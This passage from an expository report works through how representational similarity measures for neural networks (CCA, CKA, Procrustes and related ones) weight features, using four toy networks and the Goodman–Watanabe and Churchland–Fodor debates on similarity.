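On this theory, a natural property is a convex region of such a space, meaning that if two points lie in the region, so does every point on the straight line between them. Red is a plausible example, because any shade between two reds is also red. The theory explains these regions by prototypes, or best examples. If each shade belongs to its nearest prototype, the space divides into convex regions. "Grue" is unnatural in a space with one dimension for hue and one for the date of examination, because it covers green before a certain date and blue after it, but excludes much of what lies between them.

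Context enters through the weights wᵢ. A thirsty person gives colour a low weight, and a painter gives it a high one. Each context therefore has its own exact distance, but no single distance applies to all contexts. This is a strong reply to the charge that a notion that varies with context must be too vague for science, because a formula that takes context as an input can still be exact.

Choosing the dimensions of a space raises the same difficulty. Goodman asks whether middle C is more like the C an octave higher or the D next to it. Arranging notes by frequency puts D closer, while arranging them by musical harmony can put the higher C closer, and both arrangements are legitimate. Likewise, a space with "grue" and "bleen" as the ends of a dimension could make "grue" a convex region. Psychologists can map qualities using people's judgements in the laboratory, but Goodman objects that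 such experiments create a measure of similarity more than they reveal one. The laboratory is one more context, and he sees no satisfactory way to say what the ordinary context would be.

However, a map produced purely by the experiment shouldn't predict anything else. Medin and colleagues report that such maps help predict how people categorise things and how quickly they verify that a thing has some property. Different measures agree only partially. In one study, the correlation between similarity ratings and the time people took to judge whether two items were the same or different was −0.588, which leaves almost two thirds of the variation unexplained. The maps seem to capture something that people share across tasks, along with a good deal that is specific to each task.

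### Short descriptions

The last proposal is to give simple predicates more weight than complicated ones, where a predicate is simpler if its description is shorter. This weighting doesn't depend on human needs. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) applies the idea to Watanabe's complete list.

A predicate is again a set of objects, and a computer program p generates the predicate by printing that set. The program runs on a universal machine, a computer that can carry out any computation if it receives the right program. If p is |p| bits long, its weight is

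e^(−β|p|).

In physics this expression is called a Boltzmann weight, with energy in place of program length. It gives the relative probability of a state with that energy, and β is the inverse temperature. A high β means a cold system, in which low energies are much more probable. Here, it means that short programs get much more weight. Suppose a 10-bit program prints the two cats and a 13-bit program prints the indoor cat and the outdoor dog. The first program then has e^(3β) times the weight of the second, which is 8 times when β is ln 2 (about 0.69). The two programs have equal weight when β is zero.

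Let Z(x) be the total weight of all programs whose sets contain x, and Z(x, y) the total weight of those whose sets contain both x and y. Imafuku defines similarity through the quantity

W = −(1/β) ln [ Z(x, y) / Z(x) ],

which is low when x and y are similar. In the physical analogy, W is the work it takes to add y to a description of x. Its behaviour depends on β.

When β = ln 2, a program p has weight 2^(−|p|), the probability of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. These weights form the Solomonoff prior, a theoretical starting point for prediction that favours simple hypotheses. Z(x, y)/Z(x) is the probability that a random program's set contains y, given that it contains x, and W expresses this probability in bits. With Watanabe's equal weights, the ratio would be 2^(n−2)/2^(n−1) = 1/2, so W would be one bit for every pair.

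When β is very large, only the shortest programs matter. Imafuku concludes that W becomes K(y|x), the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The larger of K(y|x) and K(x|y) is known as the information distance between x and y. To get this distance, however, one has to consider only programs that print x, or x and y, and nothing more. Z(x) includes every program whose set contains x, including one that prints all the objects. If that program is the shortest for every object and every pair, then W is zero throughout, and all pairs are equally similar again.

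When β approaches zero, a program's length hardly affects its weight. The number of programs roughly doubles with each extra bit, so the sums become infinite for β below ln 2, and Imafuku has to exclude programs beyond a certain length. W then consists of K(y|x) and a term that grows in proportion to 1/β and eventually becomes much larger. Imafuku treats this as the counterpart of Watanabe's result, but the match isn't exact, because the growing term depends on how many essentially different programs generate sets containing both x and y, and this number can vary between pairs. Watanabe's constant returns exactly when length has no effect and each predicate counts once, however many programs generate it.

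One reason to favour short descriptions is that a predictor that starts from the Solomonoff prior, which gives shorter programs more weight, will eventually learn any pattern that a computer could generate. But the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. For example, a machine with "grue" and "bleen" built in would need a longer program for "green" than for "grue". The shortest programs for the same task on two universal machines differ in length by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates from one machine to the other. This constant hardly matters for very long descriptions, but it could matter a great deal for the photographs. If the translator is 1,000 bits long, switching machines could easily reverse an order based on descriptions of 10 and 13 bits.

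Imafuku accepts this dependence, and adds that the number of essentially different programs can change between machines by more than a constant. Imafuku compares the machine to a measuring device and holds that similarity is always relative to the machine used. No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program for every object, so in practice people use a stand-in such as a file compressor. The similarities then depend on which patterns that compressor exploits.

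Choosing a machine still gives a person much less freedom than choosing the weights one by one. Someone who sets sixteen weights after looking at the photographs can pair the animals however they like. If they have to choose the machine before looking, they can then adjust only β.

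## How the theorem applies to neural networks

Watanabe's theorem needs a set of objects and a list of their features. For neural networks, the objects can be inputs, such as the four photographs, and the features are then whatever distinctions a network can make between them. The objects can also be the networks themselves, and the features are then everything that may be true of a network. The theorem is a serious problem mainly when the objects are networks, because the weights on the features then have to come from the similarity measure. When the objects are inputs, a trained network already weights its features unequally.

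### Inputs as the objects

A layer holds many more features than it has neurons. A linear readout is a weighted sum of the neurons, usually with a constant added, and it can pick out features that no single neuron represents. In network A, for example, no neuron represents "is a cat or is outdoors", but this readout does:

3/4 + 1/8 × (neuron 1) − 1/4 × (neuron 2) + 1/2 × (neuron 3).

This readout equals 1 for the two cats and the outdoor dog, and 0 for the indoor dog. Other readouts of A's three neurons pick out the other fifteen classes, which completes Watanabe's list for the four photographs. The same is true of B and C. Network D has only one neuron, and its readouts pick out four classes: the cats, the dogs, all the photographs and none of them.

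A encodes some distinctions more strongly than others. If all sixteen classes counted equally in A, the photographs would be equally far apart. A difference in species adds 16 to the squared distance between two photographs, a difference in location adds 4, and a difference in the third, nameless distinction adds 1. The two cats differ in location and in the third distinction, so the squared distance between them is 5, as given in the first section. In C the same three differences add 1, 4 and 16.

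The theorem's assumption that every feature has the same weight is false of these networks. Anyone with access to the activations can measure how much species counts in A, rather than having to decide how much it should. These weights may not be good ones, however. They also may not reflect what later layers use, because the next layer can make up for a weakly encoded distinction by giving it a larger weight, as the comparison of A and C in the first section showed.

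### Networks as the objects

The theorem, as Blumson states it, holds for any two things that differ in some respect, including networks. As with the four photographs, any two of the four networks are both in four of the sixteen classes. For example, A, B and C all have three neurons, and A, B and D all place the outdoor cat closest to the indoor cat. In A and C, the squared distance between the indoor cat and the indoor dog is 17. A and D are the first and last networks in the table. Most people would ignore that last fact when comparing networks, but under the theorem it counts as much as any other, so by this measure A is exactly as similar to D as it is to B.

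A similarity measure avoids this result by weighting the facts about networks. For instance, most measures give the same score when the neurons are reordered, so the fact that A's first neuron is the one for species has no weight. Klabunde and colleagues list six groups of transformations that such measures commonly ignore, ranging from reordering the neurons to applying any invertible linear transformation and then shifting all the points together. Which of these are safe to ignore depends on the case. They point out that ignoring rotations makes no sense for word representations whose axes run between fixed opposites such as "bright" and "dark".

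Choosing which differences a similarity measure ignores determines which networks count as identical, but not how much the score should fall when two networks differ in other ways.

The weights inside the networks are facts, but they don't settle whether C or D is more similar to A. A's weights determine how much species counts when comparing two photographs, but not how much a missing distinction counts when comparing two networks. A's weights are 16, 4 and 1, and C's are 1, 4 and 16, so C draws all the distinctions that A draws, with the strengths reversed. D shares A's emphasis on species but lacks the other two distinctions. A researcher who wants to know what information a layer contains has a reason to choose C, and one who wants to know which photographs the layer places close together has a reason to choose D.

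*Mind over metrics*, an essay in The Transmitter on comparing brains and AI models, treats the meaning of "alike" as an open question. It describes many competing measures, with linear CKA as the de facto standard in machine learning.

### An earlier dispute in philosophy

Philosophers argued about much the same problem in the 1990s, when the networks were tiny and the question was about meaning. Paul Churchland had proposed a theory, known as state-space semantics, that the meaning of a concept comes from its place in the space of possible activations, so that concepts with similar meanings lie close together. *Neurosemantics* (Churchland, 2007), a later statement of this view, identifies concepts with points, regions or trajectories in such spaces.

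Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in a 1992 book that two concepts can only be close together if they are in the same space. Your space is the same as mine only if it has the same dimensions, with the same meanings. But then we need to know when two dimensions mean the same, and similarity was supposed to avoid the problem of sameness of meaning. Brains also differ in how many neurons they have and how these connect, which makes it harder to match their dimensions. Even in the small example, a point in A has three coordinates and a point in D has one, so the distance between them is undefined.

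Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed a way round this, which they developed further in a 2000 paper. Within each network, they calculate the distance between every pair of inputs, which gives n(n−1)/2 distances for n inputs. They then correlate one network's list of distances with the other's. Because they never compare a point in one network with a point in another, the neurons need not match, and nobody has to know what any of them mean. The lists have the same length however many neurons the networks have. Rotating, reflecting or shifting either network's cloud of points leaves the distances unchanged. Multiplying all of a network's activations by the same positive number changes the distances but not the result, since correlation doesn't depend on scale.

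This is a comparison of similarities, and cognitive scientists call the general idea second-order similarity. Edelman (1996), in *Representation is Representation of Similarities*, takes it from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who wrote about "second-order isomorphism" in 1968. A second-order match is between the similarities among shapes and the similarities among their representations. If a square is more like a rectangle than like a star, its representation should also be more like the rectangle's than the star's. A first-order match would be between a shape and its representation, so something in the head would have to be square when a person sees a square.

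*The notion of distal similarity is ill defined* (1998), a commentary on Edelman, objects that the similarities among the shapes themselves are not well defined. On this view, Edelman's mapping from the world to a representation is really a mapping between two descriptions. The objection is close to Watanabe's point that objects have no degree of similarity until something weights their features. But it has little force against Laakso and Cottrell, because they compare two networks, each with definite distances between its inputs, rather than comparing a network with the world.

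### What the colour experiments found

Laakso and Cottrell tried their measure on networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They supplied the samples in four formats, which they compared to the sensory systems of different species. The first gave the intensity of the light at 12 wavelengths as decimals, the second gave the same intensities as binary digits, and the third spread each intensity over five overlapping units. The fourth replaced the measurements with the three digits of a number from 1 to 627, assigned in an order that kept samples of each colour together.

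In the first experiment, five networks with different random starts learned from each format. Each network had one hidden layer of three neurons. Distances correlated at more than 0.87 between networks that shared a format, and at above 0.8 between networks trained on different formats, among the three formats that contained measurements. The correlations between formats are less impressive because the inputs were already alike. Before any training, the decimal format and the overlapping units correlated at almost 1, and the binary format correlated with each of them at about 0.6.

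The second experiment varied the size of the hidden layer from one neuron to ten. Networks with one or two neurons failed to learn the task. Among the rest, networks of different sizes trained on the same format had an average correlation of 0.934, both for the decimal format and for a variant of the numbered one. Distances in the hidden layers correlated with distances between the inputs at only 0.23 and 0.33, so the hidden layers hadn't simply copied their inputs. Networks trained on different formats correlated at only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training was the most likely reason.

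The experiments show that networks can be compared even when they have different numbers of neurons, which answers the technical part of Fodor and Lepore's challenge. They are weaker evidence that networks represent the world in similar ways. All the networks had to produce the same five labels, and any layer that gathers each colour into a tight cluster will have short distances within colours and long ones between them. That alone could produce a high correlation, even if the networks represented different shades of green in different ways.

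The measure gives more weight to strongly encoded distinctions, as the small networks show. Each network has six distances, one for each pair of photographs. In A, taking the pairs in a fixed order, these are the square roots of 5, 17, 20, 20, 17 and 5. Their correlation with the distances in the other networks is 0.99 for D, 0.96 for B and −0.73 for C. D scores highest because species dominates the distances in both A and D, even though D doesn't distinguish indoor cats from outdoor cats and every distinction in A can be recovered from B and C. Weighting distinctions by strength is a sensible choice for some purposes, but it determines whether C or D counts as more like A without providing a reason why.

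### Fodor and Lepore's reply

Churchland welcomed the measure in 1998 as a decisive answer to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that it answered a different question. Each dimension of a neural space is the activity of one neuron, while each dimension of a semantic space is a property, such as the width of a face's nose. They argue that even if the measure shows that two brains of different sizes can be in similar states, Churchland needs a further reason to conclude that those states have similar contents.

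They illustrate the gap with the concept of a rock. Suppose one person thinks of things only as hard or soft, black or white, and heavy or light. Another person gives rocks the same position on these three dimensions, but also has a dimension for how animate a thing is and considers rocks more animate than turtles. The first person's space fits inside the second's, yet few people would call their concepts of a rock similar. Network D fits inside network A in the same way, because doubling D's only neuron gives A's first neuron. D has a correlation of 0.99 with A but lacks two of A's three distinctions.

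Part of this reply doesn't apply to Laakso and Cottrell's formula. Fodor and Lepore are criticising Churchland's description, in which a smaller space is part of a larger one, but a correlation between distances doesn't require one space to contain the other. Laakso and Cottrell treat distances as content because they accept Churchland's premise that the meaning of a representation depends on its relations to other representations. Their formula measures content if that premise is right, but Fodor and Lepore don't accept it.

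Fodor and Lepore's point about weights is harder to answer. They note that a theory that defines a concept by a list of features is a special case of a semantic space, with dimensions that take only the values yes and no. Similarity in such a theory is a sum of shared features, possibly weighted, so moving from lists to spaces doesn't remove the need for weights. Suppose two people agree that being well read matters when comparing philosophers and engineers, but one thinks it matters for philosophers and the other for engineers. Fodor and Lepore ask what principle could determine how different this makes their concepts. Laakso and Cottrell's formula does give a number for two networks that differ in this way. It does this by giving a unit of activation the same weight in every neuron and counting every pair of inputs once, but neither rule comes from a theory of what matters.

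Fodor and Lepore also say that a pattern of activity need not keep its function when the same neurons are part of a larger brain. A pattern that triggers an escape in a small brain might not do so in the larger one, because its effect depends on what else the neurons connect to. Similarly, two layers in artificial networks could place all inputs at the same distances from one another while the layers after them use different parts of that information. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues raise a related problem with representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists use to compare brains and networks through their tables of similarities between inputs. They argue that researchers can go wrong when they infer a shared mechanism from such comparisons, and that this may explain some of the contradictory findings about how closely deep networks resemble primate vision.

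According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Churchland met the objection about networks of different sizes, but a theory of meaning based on similarity still faces severe obstacles. Francisco Calvo Garzón raised one of them in 2003. Two people know very different things about their grandmothers, such as their names, ages and characters. If everything a person knows helps to fix the concept, the activation patterns for "grandmother" in the two brains will be very different. The colour networks couldn't test this argument because they had all learned about the same samples.

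A similarity score can be informative without measuring what two layers mean, but it always depends on which differences between the layers count. For a researcher comparing them, how those differences are weighted therefore matters more than the dispute about meaning.

### Ignoring the strength of every distinction

One defensible response is to ignore the strength of distinctions entirely. As the first section explained, stretching a layer's activations need not change the network's output, so a measure of what the network does should perhaps ignore the stretching. Such a measure would give every pair among A, B and C a perfect score.

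The best-known measure of this kind is canonical correlation analysis (CCA). It finds a weighted sum of each network's neurons so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds more pairs in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the smaller network has no directions left. The average of the squared correlations can serve as the score.

Kornblith and colleagues prove that all measures with this invariance stop working when there are too few inputs. The rank of a representation is the number of independent directions in which its rows point, and it can't exceed the number of inputs or the number of neurons. Their Theorem 1 concerns two representations X and Y of the same n inputs, with the same number of neurons and both of rank n. If a measure s gives the same score whenever an invertible linear transformation changes its first representation,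 then

s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z)

for every representation Z. Swapping X for Y never changes a score, however different the two are.

The proof constructs a transformation that turns X into Y. Since X has rank n, none of its rows is a linear combination of the others, so a linear map can send each row to the matching row of Y. If the layer has more than n neurons, the rows of X don't span the whole space, and the map can send the remaining directions to directions outside the span of Y's rows. The resulting map A is invertible, and XA = Y. Invertible linear transformations don't change the measure's value, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

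The argument doesn't require Y to come from a sensible network. Y could be a rank-n table of random numbers, or X with its rows shuffled so that inputs have each other's representations.

The theorem needs a small adjustment to apply to CCA. Centring makes every column sum to zero, so the last row is always minus the sum of the others, and a centred representation has rank at most n−1. The proof still works if we delete the last row of X and Y, which leaves n−1 independent rows. A map that sends these rows of X to those of Y also sends the deleted row of X to the deleted row of Y.

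Network A shows the problem because it has rank 3, the maximum for four centred inputs. If A's rows for the indoor cat and the outdoor dog are swapped, the new first column is −2 times the old second column, the new second column is −1/2 times the old first, and the third is unchanged. This is an invertible linear transformation, so CCA gives the swapped network a perfect score with A.

### Whitening leads back to Watanabe

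There is a direct link between this result and the ugly duckling theorem. The derivation is this report's own.

Kornblith and colleagues show that any measure unaffected by rotations can be made unaffected by all invertible linear transformations. To do this, one first replaces the columns of each representation with perpendicular columns of length one that span the same space. This is whitening with a particular choice of scale, and it removes directions along which the activations don't vary.

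Let X be a centred representation of rank n−1, and let Q be the result of whitening it in this way. The Gram matrix of Q is QQᵀ. Multiplying a list of n numbers by QQᵀ projects the list onto the space that the columns of X span, meaning that it returns the closest list within that space. Every column of X sums to zero. The lists of n numbers that sum to zero form a space of n−1 dimensions, so the columns of X, which have rank n−1, must span all of it. The closest list that sums to zero is the original list minus its mean, and subtracting the mean is exactly what the centring matrix H does. Therefore

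QQᵀ = H.

The network has disappeared from the result, which depends only on the number of inputs. Watanabe's complete list of features has the centred Gram matrix 2^(n−2) H, the same matrix up to scale. In H, the diagonal entries are 1 − 1/n and all the others are −1/n, so the squared distance between any two inputs is

2(1 − 1/n) + 2/n = 2.

Networks A, B and C from the first section show this. Whitening them to a variance of one gave all three the same table of plus and minus ones, with every squared distance equal to 8. Scaling the columns to length one instead halves every entry, so the Gram matrix has 3/4 on the diagonal and −1/4 elsewhere, and every squared distance is 2.

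Whitening removes the weighting that made the theorem harmless for inputs. As the readouts from A showed, a layer of full rank contains every class of inputs. Once all its directions have equal strength, the photographs are as evenly spaced as if every class had been counted once. Every layer of full rank ends up with the same Gram matrix, so a measure computed from Gram matrices can't distinguish the networks either. This holds even when the layers have different numbers of neurons, which Theorem 1 doesn't cover.

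### When there are more inputs than neurons

The derivation requires a rank of n−1, so it doesn't apply to a layer with fewer than n−1 neurons. Network D, for example, has one neuron and four inputs. After whitening, the squared distance in D is 0 between two photographs of the same species and 1 between a cat and a dog, so D still distinguishes the species. A network with a single neuron for location would span a different direction, and its CCA similarity with D would be 0.

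Between these extremes, the problem shrinks gradually as the number of inputs, n, grows. If two layers of p neurons have unrelated spans, as if each were chosen at random from the n−1 available dimensions, a direction from one layer has on average a fraction p/(n−1) of its squared length inside the span of the other. This fraction is the expected CCA score. For two unrelated layers of 512 neurons, it is 1 with 513 inputs, about 0.51 with 1,000 and about 0.05 with 10,000. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional networks (a common design for images) have layers with more neurons than there are images in the training set. They say it would be odd if comparing two networks took more examples than training them.

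"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" also tested the measures on ten copies of a small image classifier, trained from different random starts. For each layer of one copy, the test checked whether the most similar layer of another copy was the corresponding one. With nine layers to choose from, guessing would be right about 11% of the time. Linear CKA was right 99.3% of the time. CCA was right 10.6% of the time using the average squared correlation and 1.4% using the average correlation.

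Theorem 1 didn't strictly apply here, because there were 50,000 images and the widest layers produced only 16,384 numbers for each. But an unrelated layer would still be expected to score about 0.33 with one of the widest layers, and much less with a narrow one. This bias toward wide layers may explain part of CCA's failure, including why its success rate was far below chance.

The results for translation models fit this explanation. All the layers in these models had the same width, and Kornblith and colleagues used 75,804 tokens as inputs. CCA now found the corresponding layer in 85% to 95% of cases, depending on where in the layer they took the activations, and linear CKA found it in 74% to 96%. The models alternate between two kinds of layer, whose activations differed in scale in a way that was consistent across models. CKA detected this pattern, but CCA could not because CCA gives every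 direction the same weight.

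## How CKA and related measures weight features

CKA could detect the difference in scale between the two kinds of layer because it gives more weight to directions with more variance. Its usual formula doesn't show these weights explicitly, but they appear when the formula is written in terms of principal directions. CCA and most of the other measures can be written the same way, and they differ mainly in how fast a direction's weight falls as its variance falls.

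### From two Gram matrices to one number

Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two layers for the same n inputs. Linear CKA takes four steps:

1. Centre both representations, which gives HX and HY.
2. Compute their Gram matrices, the tables K = HXXᵀH and L = HYYᵀH.
3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the results. The total equals tr(KL), the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix product KL.
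4. Divide by the length of each table, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The result is

CKA(X, Y) = tr(KL) / √( tr(K²) tr(L²) ).

Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) point out in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two layers' Gram matrices. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same number rescales its Gram matrix but doesn't change the angle.

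Networks A and D are a simple example. D's Gram matrix has a 1 for two photographs of the same species and a −1 for a cat and a dog. The first row of A's Gram matrix is 5.25, 2.75, −3.25, −4.75. Multiplying each entry by the matching entry in D's first row and adding the products gives 16. The other three rows also give 16 each, for a total of 64. A's matrix has length √273, or about 16.52, and D's has length 4, so their CKA is 64/(16.52 × 4) = 0.968.

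*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that on centred data, linear CKA is identical to the RV coefficient, which statisticians introduced in 1976, long before anyone applied it to neural networks.

Kornblith and colleagues show that tr(KL) also equals the sum of the squared inner products between each centred neuron in one layer and each centred neuron in the other. D's only neuron has inner products of 8, 0 and 0 with A's three neurons, so the sum is again 64.

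Linear CKA depends only on how neurons vary together, both within each of the two layers being compared and between them, so it gives zero weight to any difference that leaves these covariances unchanged. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, tested a case where this matters. A language model received the same prompts for several tasks, so its activations were the same, but each task required different words as answers. The aim was to predict which task would be best to train on in preparation for another. Comparing activations picked the best task 20% of the time, which is chance level, while a method that also used the model's errors picked it 66.7% of the time.

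### The weight of each pair of directions

To find the weights, take the positions of the n inputs along one principal direction of X and rescale this list of numbers to length one. Call the list for the i-th direction uᵢ and its eigenvalue λᵢ. For Y, call them vⱼ and μⱼ. The Gram matrix K is then the sum of λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ over all of X's directions, and L is the corresponding sum for Y. Substituting these into the formula gives the version in Kornblith and colleagues:

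CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / ( √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) √(Σⱼ μⱼ²) ).

The term (uᵢ·vⱼ)² is the squared overlap of two directions. Since the lists are centred and have length one, it is also the squared correlation between the inputs' positions along them. It is 1 if both directions arrange the inputs in the same way, possibly in reverse, and 0 if the arrangements are uncorrelated. CKA multiplies each squared overlap by both eigenvalues, so a pair of directions counts heavily only if both eigenvalues are large.

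In the four small networks, every overlap is either 1 or 0. The eigenvalues for species, location and the unnamed third distinction are 16, 4 and 1 in A, 16, 1 and 4 in B, and 1, 4 and 16 in C. For A and B, the sum is 16×16 + 4×1 + 1×4 = 264, and dividing by 273 gives a CKA of 0.967. Species contributes 256 of the 264. For A and C, the sum is 16×1 + 4×4 + 1×16 = 48, and dividing by 273 gives 0.176.

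Multiplying the eigenvalues gives high-variance directions more weight than their share of the variance. Species accounts for 76% of the variance in A, but for 94% of the total when CKA compares A with itself. The third distinction accounts for 5% of the variance and 0.4% of the total.

CCA uses the same squared overlaps but replaces every eigenvalue with 1. If p is the number of directions in the smaller representation, the mean squared correlation is

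CCA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / p.

*What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025), which compares several versions of CCA, describes this as giving equal weight to all correlated directions. By this formula, A has a perfect score with B, C and D. The score with D is perfect because D has only one direction, so p is 1 and the average leaves out the two distinctions that D lacks.

Applying CKA to whitened activations gives the same double sum but divides it by √(pq), where q is the number of directions in the larger representation. This lowers the score of A and D to 1/√3, or 0.577. So even with equal weights, researchers still have to decide whether directions found in only one of the networks should lower the score.

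### Weightings between CCA and CKA

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced singular vector CCA. This measure keeps the strongest principal directions of each layer, enough to explain 99% of the variance, and drops the rest, which Raghu and colleagues consider mostly noise. It then applies CCA to the directions it kept and averages the correlations. Each direction therefore has a weight of 1 if it is kept and 0 if it is dropped.

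The choice of cut-off can change which networks look alike. At a cut-off of 99%, A, B and C keep all their directions, and A scores 1 with each of the other networks. At 90%, A keeps species and location, B keeps species and the third distinction, and C keeps location and the third distinction. A then scores 0.5 with B, 0.5 with C and 1 with D. At 75%, A and B keep only species and C keeps only the third distinction, so A scores 1 with B, 0 with C and 1 with D.

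Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, object that a plain average assumes that all of CCA's directions are equally important. Their alternative, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), replaces the average with

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢ ρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ·xⱼ|.

Here ρᵢ is the i-th correlation that CCA finds, hᵢ is the list of the inputs' positions along the matching direction of X, rescaled to length one, and xⱼ is the list of neuron j's activations. A direction gets more weight if it accounts for more of the neurons' activations.

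They tested this on artificial data in which two networks shared some directions and also had unrelated noise directions. As the share of noise grew, the plain average fell well below the true amount of shared structure, while PWCCA stayed close to it and SVCCA fell in between. This is a fair test of whether PWCCA can ignore noise, but the researchers knew which directions were noise because they had added them. In a trained network, a weak direction might be noise or something the network needs.

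PWCCA takes its weights from only one of the two networks, so the score can change if they swap places. The score also depends on how the activity is spread over individual neurons. If only one neuron carries a direction, and its inner product with that direction is 2, the direction's weight is 2. If a rotation spreads the same activity evenly over two neurons, each has an inner product of √2 and the weight rises to 2.83, even though all distances between inputs are unchanged. For the four small networks, PWCCA gives 1 for every comparison with A, because every CCA correlation is 1 and so the weights make no difference.

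Squaring both the inner products and the correlations removes the dependence on individual neurons. As Kornblith and colleagues prove, the result is the share of X's variance that a linear regression on Y explains:

R²(X from Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ.

This measure uses X's eigenvalues but replaces all of Y's with 1. B and C each predict A perfectly, while D explains 16/21, or 0.762, of A's variance. A, however, predicts D perfectly.

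CCA, regression and CKA all belong to one family, which comes from a modified form of CCA called canonical ridge. It gives a direction with eigenvalue λ the weight

λ / (λ + κ),

where κ is a constant that the researcher sets. When κ is zero, all the weights are 1, as in CCA. When κ is very large, the weights become nearly proportional to λ, and after suitable normalisation the score approaches CKA. A very large κ for X and zero for Y gives linear regression.

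With the normalisation that leads to CKA, and κ = 2 for both networks, A is about equally similar to C (0.771) and D (0.766). With κ = 1, A is clearly more similar to C (0.890) than to D (0.706), and with κ = 4 it is clearly more similar to D (0.830) than to C (0.613). Kornblith and colleagues say that such constants make the meaning of similarity more ambiguous. But leaving the constant out still involves a choice of κ, because CCA and CKA correspond to its two extreme values. Kornblith and colleagues also acknowledge that other weightings of the overlaps may be more appropriate in some settings.

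### Procrustes similarity

Procrustes similarity rotates or reflects one cloud of points to fit the other as closely as possible. It is computed from the matrix of inner products between the centred neurons of the two layers. The singular values of this matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. Procrustes similarity is their sum divided by √(tr(K) tr(L)). The numerator of CKA is the sum of their squares, so large singular values have more influence on CKA than on Procrustes similarity.

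When the principal directions of the two networks match one to one, as they do in A, B and C, the formula becomes

Procrustes(X, Y) = Σᵢ √(λᵢ μᵢ) / √( Σᵢ λᵢ Σᵢ μᵢ ).

For A and B this is (16 + 2 + 2)/21 = 0.952, and for A and C it is (4 + 4 + 4)/21 = 0.571.

Harvey and colleagues prove that the Procrustes score equals the normalised Bures similarity, which can be computed directly from the Gram matrices without any rotation. Procrustes and CKA can therefore be computed from the same two matrices, but their scores often differ, and Harvey and colleagues found that the difference can be a factor of two or three. For A and C, the Procrustes score is more than three times the CKA score.

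Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out how much each measure drops if random noise of the same variance replaces the activity along one principal direction. If direction k is lost in this way, the similarity to the original is approximately

CKA ≈ Σ λᵢ² (without k) / Σ λᵢ² (all directions),

Procrustes ≈ Σ λᵢ (without k) / Σ λᵢ (all directions).

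For a layer with many inputs and variances in the same proportions as A's, losing the weakest direction would reduce CKA only to 0.996 and Procrustes to 0.952. Losing the middle direction would reduce them to 0.941 and 0.810. Cloos and colleagues confirmed the pattern on five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains.

They also started from random numbers and adjusted them step by step to make them more similar to such recordings. The strongest directions of the recordings appeared first under both measures, but weaker ones appeared only at much higher scores under CKA than under Procrustes. In the dataset where they mapped which combinations of scores were possible, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not the reverse.

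In a real language model, CKA can fail to detect the removal of nearly all principal directions. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted the principal directions of the last layer of BERT, an early language model, one by one, starting with the weakest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical difference between two copies of BERT with different random starts. PWCCA detected the change after about 55% of the directions were deleted, Procrustes after about 85%, and CKA only after 97%. By then, the accuracy of a linear classifier of film review sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%. Part of the gap comes from the different threshold for each measure, but CKA's small weights for weak directions would produce this kind of delay.

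### The scores of the four networks

The table below compares network A with the other three. Its last row gives the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 1, which is the share of photographs that have the same closest neighbour in both networks.

| Measure | Weight of a pair of directions | A and B | A and C | A and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
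| CKA on whitened activations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.577 |
| Linear regression, predicting A | A's eigenvalue | 1 | 1 | 0.762 |
| Procrustes | square root of the product of the eigenvalues | 0.952 | 0.571 | 0.873 |
| CKA | product of the eigenvalues | 0.967 | 0.176 | 0.968 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | no explicit weight | 1 | 0 | 1 |

CKA gives B and D the same similarity to A, although B has kept all three of A's distinctions and D has lost two of them. Whitening the activations first reverses the order of C and D. The formula for nearest-neighbour overlap doesn't include eigenvalues, but the measure agrees with CKA here because the strongest distinctions largely determine which photographs are closest together.

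These scores are all correct, but the similarity of 0.968 between A and D almost entirely reflects how the two networks represent species. It could be misread as a comparison of everything in them.

Trained networks may be less free to differ than four tables of made-up numbers. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that the choice of measure hardly matters for networks that solve hard tasks. They prove a result about two networks that have only as many neurons as such a task requires. If a linear map plus a constant shift turns one network's activations exactly into the other's at two adjacent layers, then the individual neurons of the earlier layer also match.

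This is a strong result about which distinctions the networks draw, but matching neurons may differ by a constant factor if they are ReLU neurons, a common type that outputs zero for any negative value. A and C match in this way, and their CKA is 0.176. Exact matches between ReLU neurons therefore don't guarantee that measures that weight features differently will agree. For a smoother type of neuron, the theorem requires the factor to be 1, so the strengths must agree as well.

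### How far a network is from equal weighting

CKA can also measure how far a single network departs from Watanabe's equal weights. The previous section showed that the complete list of features has the centred Gram matrix H, up to scale, so one can calculate the CKA between H and the network's Gram matrix K.

Since K is already centred, multiplying it by H changes nothing, and tr(KH) is just tr(K), the sum of the eigenvalues. H has n−1 eigenvalues equal to 1 and one equal to 0, so its length is √(n−1). Therefore

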